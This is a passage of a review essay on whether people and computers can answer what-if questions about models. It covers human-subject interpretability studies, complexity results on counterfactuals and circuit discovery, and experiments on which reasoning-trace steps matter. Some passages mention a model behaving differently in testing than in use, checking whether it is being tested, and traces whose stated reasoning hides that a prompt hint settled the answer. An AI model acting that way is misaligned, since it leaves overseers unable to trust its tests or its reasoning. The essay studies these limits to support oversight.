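Part of the extra time comes from the additional lines. The rule sets had three recurring concepts on average, so naming them added three definitions. At the 2018 rate of 3 to 4 seconds per line, these would account for 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the effect. At the 2019 rate, they would account for only 3 or 4 seconds. However, a definition probably takes longer to process than an ordinary line, because people could skip rules that didn't apply but needed every definition to reach the answer.

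The names also gave people little help. Nobody is used to treating "checking the news or coughing" as one thing, and the name "windy" suggests something else. In the 2019 experiments each name appeared only twice in the rules, so people had little chance to make up the time they spent learning it. Lage and colleagues add that people may find it easier to work through one long line than to look something up in a second one. They want to see whether the result holds for familiar concepts that recur more often, and they cite earlier work in which concepts that people recognised sometimes sped up simulation.

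These experiments are therefore weak evidence that named parts never help. They do show that labeling part of a model isn't enough to make it easier to work with, which matters for anyone who wants to divide a network into named modules. Lage and colleagues report similar trends in all three tasks, but their regressions estimate a single effect of naming across them, so there is no separate figure for what-if questions.

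### Seeing a model and catching its mistakes

An overseer often wants to predict what a model will do and to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested people on both, using a model that estimates apartment prices in New York. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 3,800 people through Mechanical Turk across four experiments.

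Some participants were given a model that priced apartments using two features. It added \$350,000 for each bathroom and \$1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted \$260,000. Others were given a model with eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. In each group, half saw the calculation and half saw only the resulting price. The two models made nearly identical predictions, and everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment.

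In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's price for an apartment before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature calculation came closest, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw the eight-feature calculation did worst, even compared with people who saw no calculation. The researchers hadn't planned this last comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments. People who saw no calculation could still judge from the ten practice apartments, and that seems to have worked better than looking at eight weights.

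Nobody in these experiments had to answer an explicit what-if question. The two-feature model makes such questions very easy, though, because the screen shows that one more bathroom adds \$350,000 to the model's prediction, whatever the other facts are.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model was too simple to account for how odd three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom apartment, so its price of about \$1.5 million was too high. People who could see the calculation corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

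The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people had estimated all the prices themselves before they heard of any model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible calculation had distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the calculation once again corrected the model less. Among people who got a message about the unusual combination, there was no significant difference.

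People who couldn't see the calculation also tended to guess too low when predicting the model's price for such apartments. They apparently assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout. This assumption was wrong, but it may have helped them give a more sensible price of their own. So a reviewer can predict a model well and still be bad at noticing its mistakes.

Seeing the calculation can still help reviewers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found their test apartments by looking at the model's weights, which showed that it overvalued bathrooms. They say this would have been more difficult with a hidden model. Finding a change that matters is harder than the participants' task, which was to assess one apartment after another.

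### Later studies and the limits of the early ones

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) later used similar tasks to examine how well people understand recommendations made for a group. People again answered what-if questions less accurately than questions about the system's ordinary output. They also took longer on what-if questions, averaging 112 to 114 seconds compared with 48 to 59, whether they had a text explanation, a graph or no explanation. A likely reason is that each what-if question required several simulations in a row. These results agree with Lage and colleagues' findings on a quite different kind of system, although the study did not repeat their experiment.

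*Rules or Weights?* (2026) is closer to the study by Slack and colleagues, since it compares decision-tree explanations with weight-based ones at low and high complexity. In its what-if task, however, participants have to find a change to an attribute that alters the AI's prediction. None of the 2018 and 2019 studies included this task, so their scores are weak evidence of how well people would do at it.

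Participants in the early studies had only minutes of training. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of their 900 recruits. Narayanan and colleagues kept about three quarters of theirs. Because the researchers removed most of the people who struggled, the scores overestimate how well people in general would do. A professional reviewer with weeks of practice should still do better than these participants, and probably much better on the regressions, where the main problem seems to have been understanding the procedure.

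The tasks were also artificial. Made-up data and aliens prevent people from relying on what they know about the subject, which helps in measuring how well they can follow a model. Real reviewers have such knowledge, which could help them notice a strange case or lead them to expect sensible behaviour from a model that doesn't behave sensibly, as happened with the three-bathroom apartment. Slack and colleagues see their two tasks as a minimum, so a model shouldn't count as understandable if people can't do even these.

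The finding that complexity made people slower without making them less accurate also depends on the experiment's conditions. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they measured response times only for correct answers. In pilot studies, asking people to respond quickly or within a time limit made them much less accurate. A reviewer who must finish a fixed number of cases a day may therefore make more mistakes when complexity increases, instead of taking longer.

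## Which what-if questions are hard for any reviewer

Most people in these experiments had to judge one stated change at a time. A computer could have settled each question by running the model once more, however hard people found it. Another run takes little time even for a large network. A language model with seven billion weights does roughly seven billion multiplications for each token it writes. A person doing one per second without a break would need about 220 years, while suitable hardware needs a fraction of a second.

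But overseers often ask questions that don't specify a change, such as whether any prompt could make the model reveal a password, or whether the model would refuse a particular request whatever else the user wrote. A single run can't always answer these questions, and for some of them, no efficient method seems to work, whether a person or a machine applies it.

### One change or every change

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) uses a small model that decides where to take a friend. The model chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing, and on freezing days if she likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

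Suppose the day is mild, the friend likes climbing, and the model chooses the mountain. A reviewer says the model would have chosen something else if the friend had liked skiing. The reviewer is right about this mild day, since one run confirms that the model would choose the cinema. But someone might think the reviewer means that the model never chooses the mountain for a skier, which is false because it does so on freezing days. Amgoud and Cooper call a change weakly valid if it alters the decision in the given case, and strongly valid if no case that includes the new value gets the old decision.

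Checking strong validity takes only three runs here, one for each kind of weather. The number multiplies with every further input. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has

$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

possible combinations. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than eight years of 40-hour weeks, and with an error rate of 1% would get about 10,500 of them wrong. A computer that runs the model a million times per second would finish in about a second. With 60 inputs, however, the same computer would need more than 36,000 years.

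Limiting the size of the change greatly reduces the number of changes to test. Only 1,350 changes affect between one and three of the 20 inputs. With 1,000 inputs there are about 167 million such changes, which is still feasible to run on a small model. Language models have far more possible inputs. If a prompt has 100 tokens and each could be any of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible prompts.

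### NP, coNP and the level above

These counts are for the most obvious method, trying everything, and a cleverer method might avoid most of the work. Complexity theory studies how fast the work must grow as the problem gets larger, even with the best method. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applied it to questions about models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

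A question is in the class P if some method always answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually call such questions tractable.

NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which anyone can quickly confirm a "yes" from a short piece of evidence. One example is whether changing at most $k$ inputs can flip a model's output. The evidence is the change itself, which two runs are enough to confirm, but finding the right change is difficult. For Dana, the answer is "no" if $k$ is 1 and "yes" if $k$ is 2, because she has to fix both her payments and her debts.

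For a question in coNP, short evidence can confirm a "no" answer. One such question is whether certain inputs fix the output whatever the other inputs are. Dana's missed payments fix the output "refuse", because the program refuses her whatever she owes. One approved applicant with Dana's income would refute a claim that her income alone fixes the output.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written $\Sigma_2^p$, contains questions such as whether some set of at most $k$ inputs fixes the output. Write $x$ for the actual input, $S$ for the set of inputs held at their actual values, $z$ for any setting of the others, and $M$ for the model. The question is then whether

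$$\text{there is an } S \text{ with } |S| \le k \text{ such that, for every } z,\quad M(x_S; z) = M(x).$$

Even a reviewer who is given the right set must answer the coNP question about all the remaining inputs to confirm that the set works. For 20 inputs, a computer could first store the output for every combination. Trying every set with every setting of the other inputs would then take $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, look-ups, because each input is either held fixed, free and "yes", or free and "no".

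A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other question in the class. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete questions have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it. The hardness results in this section depend on that assumption or similar ones.

### Results for three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues compared decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer networks. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin and whose paths never test the same input twice. A perceptron outputs "yes" if its weighted total is at least zero, like the logistic regression in Slack and colleagues' study. The multilayer networks work like the neural networks in that study.

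| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs fix the output, whatever the others do? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Do some $k$ or fewer inputs fix the output? | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

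The class #P contains counting questions, and its complete questions are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

A reviewer can easily find the smallest change that flips a decision tree's output by counting, for each leaf with the opposite output, how many inputs would have to change to reach it, and taking the smallest count. For a perceptron, the reviewer can flip inputs one at a time, starting with the one that moves the total furthest toward the opposite output, and never has to test combinations. In an example adapted from Barceló and colleagues, the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the inputs are yes, no and yes, and the constant is zero. The total is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the output is "yes". Flipping the first input lowers the total by 3, flipping the second lowers it by 5, and flipping the third raises it by 2, so the reviewer would flip the second input first to reach "no".

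The shortcut works because each input has the same effect whatever the others are. In a multilayer network, one input's effect can depend on all the others. Halford and colleagues' participants could not handle this kind of interaction once it involved five factors.

Finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes a model's output is hard for a decision tree but easy for a perceptron. Counting is easier for the tree, so the theory doesn't rank the two models overall. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study clearly did better with trees, though they answered simpler questions than these. Barceló and colleagues explicitly don't claim that their measure is the right one for human understanding.

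Models made of rules can also be hard, and the lender's program is easy only because it is short. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves that finding a small change that flips the output is hard for rule sets and ordered rule lists, even when the analysis treats the size of the change as a small parameter.

### A puzzle built into a network

Researchers can show that a question about networks is hard by building a network around a problem already known to be hard. Barceló and colleagues used the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. An example is deciding whether $k$ cameras, each placed at a junction of a building's corridors, can watch every corridor from at least one end.

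Each junction becomes one input, which is 1 if it has a camera and 0 if it doesn't. The requirement then becomes a logical formula: for every corridor, there is a camera at one end or the other. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any such formula into a network, gate by gate. For this formula a shorter construction works. For a corridor between junctions $u$ and $v$, add a unit that computes

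$$h_{uv} = \max(0,\; 1 - u - v).$$

Each corridor's unit outputs 1 if neither end has a camera, and 0 otherwise. The last layer adds up these outputs, reverses the sign of the total, and outputs "yes" if the result is at least zero. So the network outputs "yes" exactly when every corridor has a camera at one or both ends.

Suppose four junctions, A, B, C and D, lie in a row with three corridors between them. With no cameras, all three units output 1, the total is −3, and the answer is "no". Setting B to 1 covers two corridors but leaves the one between C and D uncovered, so the answer is still "no". Setting both B and C to 1 covers all three and changes the answer to "yes". The smallest change that flips the output is therefore the same size as the smallest set of cameras that covers every corridor. Any method that quickly found the smallest change in every network would also quickly solve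 every camera puzzle, and therefore every other problem in NP.

Each unit has two inputs and one subtraction rule, so a reviewer could answer any single what-if question about the network on paper. The task is hard only when the reviewer has to find the best change among very many.

A hard network can also be shallow, like the one above, which has a single layer between input and output. Barceló and colleagues used a finer analysis to test whether depth matters, and showed that the smallest-change question is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. Their result relies on a further unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

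### Settling for a change that is good enough

A reviewer rarely needs the very smallest change. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, asked whether a rough answer is easier to find. They gave each proposed change a score, where lower is better:

$$\text{score} = (\text{new output} - \text{wanted output})^2 + \lambda \cdot \text{cost of the change},$$

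where $\lambda$ sets how much the cost matters. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. The result holds for networks with one hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and models that average the outputs of the most similar stored examples. It assumes yes-or-no inputs.

The proof also encodes a 3-SAT puzzle in the model. 3-SAT asks whether some setting of yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three parts. The network outputs 0, the target, if the setting meets every condition, and at least a huge number $M$ if it doesn't. Let $c$ be the highest possible penalty for a change and $K$ the factor by which the method may miss the best score, and set $\lambda = 1$. If the puzzle has a solution, the best score is at most $c$, so the method must return a score of at most $Kc$.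 Missing the target adds at least $M^2$ to the score. If $M$ is chosen so that $M^2 > Kc$, the method must therefore hit the target exactly, which solves the puzzle.

The enormous factor is a little misleading because it comes from the penalty for missing the target. The proof shows that reaching the target at all can be hard. It doesn't show that the smallest change is hard to approximate once someone has found a change that works. On that question, Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier result by Weng and colleagues, in which the unavoidable factor is roughly the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, or about 14 for a million neurons.

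Reviewers can often start from a change they know flips the output. Suppose the records contain an approved application that differs from a refused one in 20 yes-or-no facts. Changing all 20 in the refused application gets it approved. The reviewer can then undo the changes one at a time, keeping each reversal that preserves the approval, and stop when undoing any remaining change would lose it. This takes at most $20 + 19 + \dots + 1 = 210$ runs. The remaining changes still flip the output, though a smaller set may exist. Artelt and colleagues similarly suggest looking for useful changes instead of the closest possible one.

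### Finding the part of a network that matters

What-if questions about internal parts have the same structure. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons that produces some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the problem of finding a circuit in a multilayer network. Most language models contain networks of this kind.

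Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces a network's output is NP-complete for one given input and $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful in tests often fail on other inputs. That is plausible, although a badly designed search could also produce such circuits.

They also studied which neurons to remove to change the output, and which activations to replace to produce a chosen output. For a single input, these questions are NP-complete when the number of neurons is limited. Finding the smallest such set is also hard to approximate in all five ways they considered, including with methods that only need to be right with high probability.

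One of their questions captures the problem of overdetermination by asking whether the output stays the same when any $k$ or fewer neurons in a given group are removed. Dana still refuses if either rule is deleted, but not if both are. In a network, this question is coNP-complete, but the work grows exponentially only with the size of the group, not the size of the network. A reviewer who suspects ten components has 1,023 combinations to test, which is feasible even for a large model. However, these tests can't rule out backups outside those ten.

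Weaker requirements also make it easy to search for circuits. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential for doing so. A reviewer can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back, which takes at most one run per neuron. The reviewer then knows that removing that last neuron from the circuit changes the output, but should be careful about drawing other what-if conclusions, because the rest of the circuit's neurons may be superfluous. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that when popular automated methods work, it is because they solve this easier problem. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is an example of later work by others on circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

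### From the theorems to human overseers

Without several further steps, the theorems don't support the conclusion that the relevant questions are intractable and that people therefore can't oversee neural networks.

These hardness results concern worst cases: NP-completeness means no method is fast on every network, assuming P differs from NP. The camera network is hard because someone built a puzzle into it, and a network trained to recognise spam may contain nothing comparable. Programs that solve logical puzzles like 3-SAT handle many large examples well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that the NP-complete questions about circuits can be translated for such programs.

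Adolfi and colleagues defend the focus on worst cases because so little is known about which problems are typical. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. For instance, if many different circuits produce the same behaviour, a search may find one quickly. But they wrote in 2025 that the available evidence was against such structure, because existing methods often find unfaithful or oversized circuits, with results that vary between tasks. These failures are a reason for caution, but the cause could be hard problems or poor methods.

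The theorems also describe how computing time grows with the size of the model, so they don't rule out a quick answer for a particular network. A computer can answer every question in the table exactly for a model with 20 inputs. A decision tree with a million branches counts as tractable, although nobody could take it in. Slack and colleagues' participants did little better than guessing on single changes to a tiny network, a task that complexity theory treats as trivial. So the boundary between tractable and intractable questions doesn't match the limits of human reviewers.

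The theorems apply to machines as well as people, so they give no reason to think that human limits cause the difficulty or that replacing the reviewer with a computer would remove it. They do suggest that a machine could search for examples and a person could check them. If a machine finds a prompt that makes a model reveal a password, a person can confirm it with one run. If the machine finds nothing, the person has no comparable evidence that no such prompt exists. There may be a short proof of this for a particular network, but most computer scientists believe that there isn't always one. Overseers should therefore expect it to be much easier to show that a behavior is possible than to rule it out.

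### What sampling can answer

Allowing exceptions makes some of these questions much easier. To test whether certain inputs determine the output, a reviewer can hold them constant, set the others at random, and run the model repeatedly. If the output never changes in $N$ independent runs, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it changes in less than about $3/N$ of cases. With 3,000 runs, that limit is 0.1%, regardless of how many inputs the model has.

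Barceló and colleagues show that, under the usual assumptions about complexity, no efficient method can approximate the number of "yes" settings for every multilayer network with an error that is small relative to the true number. Sampling doesn't contradict this result, because its error is small only relative to the number of all possible settings. It therefore can't distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in a billion cases from one that never occurs. That may be good enough for a loan model, but it isn't if an adversary is looking for the one prompt that works, or if the random settings don't resemble the cases the model will be used on.

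Finding a small set of inputs that usually determines the output remains difficult. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note that, for a single case, finding such a set from which nothing can be removed is NP-hard, even for decision trees. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP. The difficulty arises because holding one more input fixed can make the original output less likely.

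Suppose a different lender refuses only self-employed applicants without a guarantor. It approves an applicant who is self-employed and has a guarantor. If both facts vary at random, the lender approves 75% of applicants. Fixing only self-employment lowers the rate to 50%, while fixing only the guarantor raises it to 100%. A reviewer who adds facts one by one may therefore seem to move away from the answer.

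Averaging over many cases removes this problem, because fixing another input never lowers the average. Bassan and colleagues prove that, even for a neural network, one can quickly find a set of inputs that is sufficient on average over a given dataset and from which no input can be removed without losing that sufficiency. Such a set describes which inputs generally affect the model's output in that dataset, but it may be wrong about an individual case such as Dana's.

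### Computations without a shortcut

A broader argument against prediction is that some computations are irreducible, meaning that nobody can find the result with less work than running them. Certain simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells seem to be irreducible, and changing one cell at the start can alter the whole later pattern. If a large network acting in a complicated environment is also irreducible, an overseer can't predict its behaviour in detail by studying its internal parts and would have to run it instead.

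For a stated change, this is hardly an obstacle, since the overseer would run the model anyway. The argument is stronger when running the model is dangerous or when nobody can recreate the situation. A model might behave differently in use than in testing, and an overseer would want to know that beforehand.

Even then, irreducibility doesn't show that coarse facts about a model can't be worked out, though it is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts of what the model will do in unfamiliar conditions. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program without doing comparable work, but anyone who knows how strong it is can predict that it will beat a beginner. An overseer may likewise be able to work out that a model checks whether it is being tested, and that its behaviour depends on the result, without predicting its exact words. Predictability is also a matter of degree. Chemists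 make reliable predictions with simplified models, while ecologists often can't, and it is unclear which case neural networks resemble more.

### What a bound on human reviewers would need

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) comes closer to a limit on human readers. It proves that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, no explanation of it can be both interpretable and completely faithful. The proof uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. The basic idea is that a completely faithful explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the model's behaviour. If good performance in a complex environment requires a long program, a short explanation can't contain enough information.

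This limit applies only to completely faithful explanations. The paper suggests dropping that requirement in most applications but doesn't quantify how accurate a short, imperfect explanation could be. It also doesn't account for computing time. A short program can take a very long time to run, so an explanation could be short enough to read but impossible for a person to work through.

A useful bound would set an upper limit on how often a reviewer with a given amount of time and given tools can be right about a particular kind of question and trained network. Proving it would require knowing how many inferences a typical question takes with the best available method, since each inference adds a risk of error. But computer scientists find it extremely difficult to prove such minimums even for simple problems. The bound also wouldn't apply to a reviewer who can hand the work to a computer,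 unless it covered the computer too.

Researchers also need to measure how well people answer these questions. Participants would have to search for a change or rule one out, which they didn't have to do in the 2018 and 2019 experiments. Networks with about 20 yes-or-no inputs would suit such a study, because a computer can find the right answer by checking all of the roughly one million combinations, but a participant with an hour and a sheet of paper can't check them all.

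## Judging which steps of a reasoning trace matter

The early experiments gave people models small enough to work through by hand, which nobody can do with a language model. But a language model's reasoning trace is in ordinary language, and readers soon form a view of which steps led to which. Levy and colleagues tested whether those views are correct.

### Fifty questions about traces

The researchers had two openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Because the problems were easy, participants could concentrate on the links between steps instead of the mathematics. To find out which earlier sentences influenced a target sentence, the researchers used the deletion test described earlier, in which the model rewrites the target with one earlier sentence removed. An AI model then rated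 how similar each new sentence was to the original in meaning and role, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Each question showed a problem and the reasoning trace up to a target step. Participants had to pick the only one of four earlier sentences whose deletion would have changed the target significantly. As a hint, they also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence. The researchers used only targets from the first 20 steps, which kept the reading short.

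One problem concerns a dance class of 20 students, 4 of whom take contemporary dance. In the trace, the model calculates that 16 remain, notes that 25% of them take jazz, and then writes the target sentence, "Let me calculate 25% of 16." The crucial sentence is the one that subtracts 4 from 20. Without it, the model asks what "remaining" refers to. Most participants answered this problem correctly.

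The 80 people who passed the attention checks each answered 50 questions and were right 29.0% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. The standard deviation between people was 8.6 points, compared with about 6 expected from guessing, so some participants may have been slightly better at the task than others, though none did well.

Agreement between participants was also a weak sign that an answer was correct. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was correct on 10 of them (40%). (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of questions out of 25 produces that figure.) Someone guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time.

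Participants' backgrounds made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Those with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28%, and the rest scored 30%. The 12 participants who were unfamiliar with reasoning traces scored 30%, and the others scored 29%. Participants spent 52 seconds per question on average, and slower answers were no more accurate. This doesn't rule out a benefit from extra time, because participants chose how long to spend and may have spent longer on the questions they found hard.

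Which model had written the trace was the only factor that clearly affected participants' accuracy. They scored 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen score is below chance, so something in the text led participants to wrong answers. But there were only about 25 questions per model, and a different selection might have produced a smaller gap.

### Reasoning or the flow of wording

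In a question based on a problem about sprints, the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting this sentence changed what the model wrote, even though it contains no number, no fact about the problem and no inference. A reader looking for the step that the target logically depends on would probably rule it out first.

A similar question shows how that can happen. Carla is downloading a file when her computer restarts, and she has to begin again. The target sentence is the question of whether this means she loses all her progress. Most participants thought the sentence describing the restart was crucial, but the correct answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model reworded it a few lines later, writing "Let me break it down step by step" in place of the target. The question about lost progress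 may well have followed, but the test compares only the sentence in the target's position, which had changed.

In another question, the model has already calculated that Kylar's 16 glasses cost \$64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose the step that calculates the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went on to state the total instead of checking it. Perhaps a conversational opening makes a conversational "Wait" more likely later, but deleting the sentence isn't enough to confirm this.

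These are real effects on the text, so the answers are correct for the question that participants had to answer. But an overseer usually wants to know what the model's conclusion depended on. Both versions included the \$64, and most people would presumably have predicted correctly that the final answer didn't depend on "Okay, let's see."

Levy and colleagues think readers must be able to find the influential steps in a trace to understand the model through it. Their results are good evidence that readers can't predict how a trace would have continued, but weaker evidence that they can't predict its conclusion, because the researchers regenerated only the target sentence. A different continuation may change the conclusion, for example if the model stops to check its work and corrects a mistake, but on grade-school problems it will rarely have made one.

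Participants could have avoided some other wrong answers by reading the trace carefully. In a problem about sheep in three cities, the target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's flock. Most participants chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the trace repeats that fact directly before the target, so deleting the earlier mention removes no information. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep."

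### Deleting a sentence or sampling again

Because Levy and colleagues turned off the model's randomness, their test can also count a deletion that barely changes the model's probabilities and miss one that changes them a lot. With randomness off, the model always writes the most probable word. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 51% and "Therefore" has 49%. If deleting a sentence shifts two points from "Wait" to "Therefore", the model writes "Therefore", and the test counts the sentence as influential. If deleting another sentence lowers the probability of "Wait" from 95% to 55%, the model still writes "Wait", and the test finds no influence.

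Deletion also leaves a text that the model might never have written, with later sentences that may refer to the missing one.

Resampling, which Macar and colleagues also use, avoids this. The researcher cuts the trace just before a step and lets the model continue from there many times, so every continuation is something the model could have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* to measure how much each step affects the final answer. The readers in that study were AI models, not people.

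Let $s$ be the problem plus the trace so far, and $a$ the next step. $V(s)$ is the probability that a continuation from $s$ ends in the same final answer as the original trace. $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once the step is in place. The step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning, is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

In a trace on a competition geometry problem, one step suggests that the problem setup may contain an error, and a later step suggests that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like routine self-checks. The first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, but the second uncovered a sign error in the point's placement and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

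Du and colleagues generated 1,800 traces from each of three small Qwen3 models, with "thinking" mode turned off, on 180 problems ranging from grade-school questions to competition mathematics. They treated each block of text between blank lines as a step and sampled 50 continuations at every step. Fifty samples per step are too few to compare neighbouring steps directly, because a single comparison reliably detects only differences of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 392 samples per step. They therefore looked for places where the probability jumps from one stable level to another, and pooled all the samples on each side of the jump.

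The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. When they split the samples in half and repeated the measurement, 97% to 99% of these steps passed again. For a simple step-by-step comparison, the figure was 10% to 36%.

In the main test, 1.8% of steps were consequential. For the one model also run in thinking mode, which produces much longer traces, the figure was about 0.5%. Both figures are a little low because the method misses many small jumps and discards any it can't attribute to a single step. It also isn't designed to detect a gradual rise, such as ten steps that each add a few points. Even so, a reviewer who picks a step at random will usually pick one that made little difference to the answer.

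### How a necessary step can have no advantage

A step can have a low advantage even when the answer depends on it. Suppose a language model assesses a loan applicant with a clean payment record, debts of 30,000 and an income of 40,000. In its trace, the model writes "Half of 40,000 is 20,000", notes that the debts are higher, and refuses the loan. The refusal depends on that calculation. But if the trace were cut just before the calculation and continued from there, a capable model would nearly always make the same calculation and refuse the loan again.

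Let $r$ be the probability that the model writes the step at this point, $q_1$ the probability of a refusal if it does, and $q_0$ the probability if it writes something else. Before the step, the probability of a refusal is the weighted average

$$V = r q_1 + (1-r) q_0.$$

Subtracting this from $q_1$ gives the advantage:

$$A = q_1 - V = (1-r)(q_1 - q_0).$$

If the refusal depends entirely on the step, $q_1 = 1$ and $q_0 = 0$, so with $r = 0.99$ the advantage is only 0.01. Du and colleagues use the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in its trace, so none of the partial results has any advantage even though each is necessary.

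The difference $q_1 - q_0$ is closer to what most people mean when they ask whether a step mattered. Du and colleagues prove that it equals $A/(1-r)$, but they didn't measure it. To do so, someone would have to decide which resampled steps really differ from the original, which they can't do from wording alone. There is also almost nothing to compare when the model almost always writes the same thing. At $r = 0.99$, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 continuations leaves the step out. Du and colleagues point out that a measure of this kind in *Thought Anchors* has the same weakness.

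In the loan example, "What if this step weren't there?" has at least two correct answers. The refusal would have disappeared if the step's content had never appeared, but it would almost certainly have stayed if the model had generated the trace again from that point. A reviewer who gives one answer when the researcher measured the other will get a low score without having misunderstood the model.

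### AI judges and trained critics

Du and colleagues gave four AI judges the problem, the correct solution, the whole trace and one of its steps, and asked how much that step had changed the probability of the final answer. A judge that always answered "not at all" would be right about 98% of steps but would never find an important one. The researchers therefore ranked the steps by the judges' scores and measured how strongly the important ones were concentrated at the top, averaged over the whole ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02 and a perfect one scores 1.

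The labels come from a limited number of samples, so even a judge that knew every true advantage would disagree with some of the labels. To allow for this, the researchers scored estimates from half of the samples against labels from the other half, which gave a noise ceiling of about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065.

Larger judges did better than smaller ones, but only when the researchers asked them directly for a step's effect. When the researchers instead asked for the probability of the final answer before and after the step and took the difference, judges of every size did about as badly as a random ranking.

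The researchers also trained models, which they called critics, on traces whose measurements were known, then tested them on other traces. The results depended heavily on whether the trace had ended in a right or a wrong answer:

| Result in the main test | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' score for the whole ranking | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
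| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Noise ceiling for the top 0.5% | 61–62% | 72% |

If a critic picks its top five from 1,000 steps, about three will be consequential when the final answers are wrong, and fewer than one when they are right. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in traces from a larger model.

They suggest that the critics' success with wrong answers may be partly an artefact, because the consequential step in those traces is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. The models seem to have produced many of these answers at the end without building up to them. Another possibility is that an obvious mistake is easier to recognise than the step that made a solution work.

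These scores aren't comparable with those of Levy and colleagues' participants. The AI judges had to find a few steps among dozens or hundreds, while the participants had four options and a hint. The judges also had to predict effects on the answer instead of on the next sentence, so the objection about the flow of wording doesn't apply to their poor scores.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

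A step can't do much to raise the probability of a correct answer if that probability is already near 100%. With thinking mode on, the smallest model in Du and colleagues' study was more likely than not to reach the right answer from every point in the trace, including the first step, in 61% of its traces. With thinking mode off, this was true of 24% of its traces. Traces on easier problems were also less likely to contain a consequential step. Levy and colleagues took their questions from GSM8K, which was among the easiest sets.

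A hint in the prompt can also settle the answer. Du and colleagues gave a model 100 anecdotes in which readers of an online forum had clearly judged the author to be in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the model's traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the model's answer matched the expert's 95% of the time, and only 15% of traces contained a consequential step. In one example, the trace compares the arguments for several paragraphs and mentions the expert only near the end. Nearly every continuation from the first step onward had ended in the same answer, though a reader might think the expert's opinion decided it near the end.

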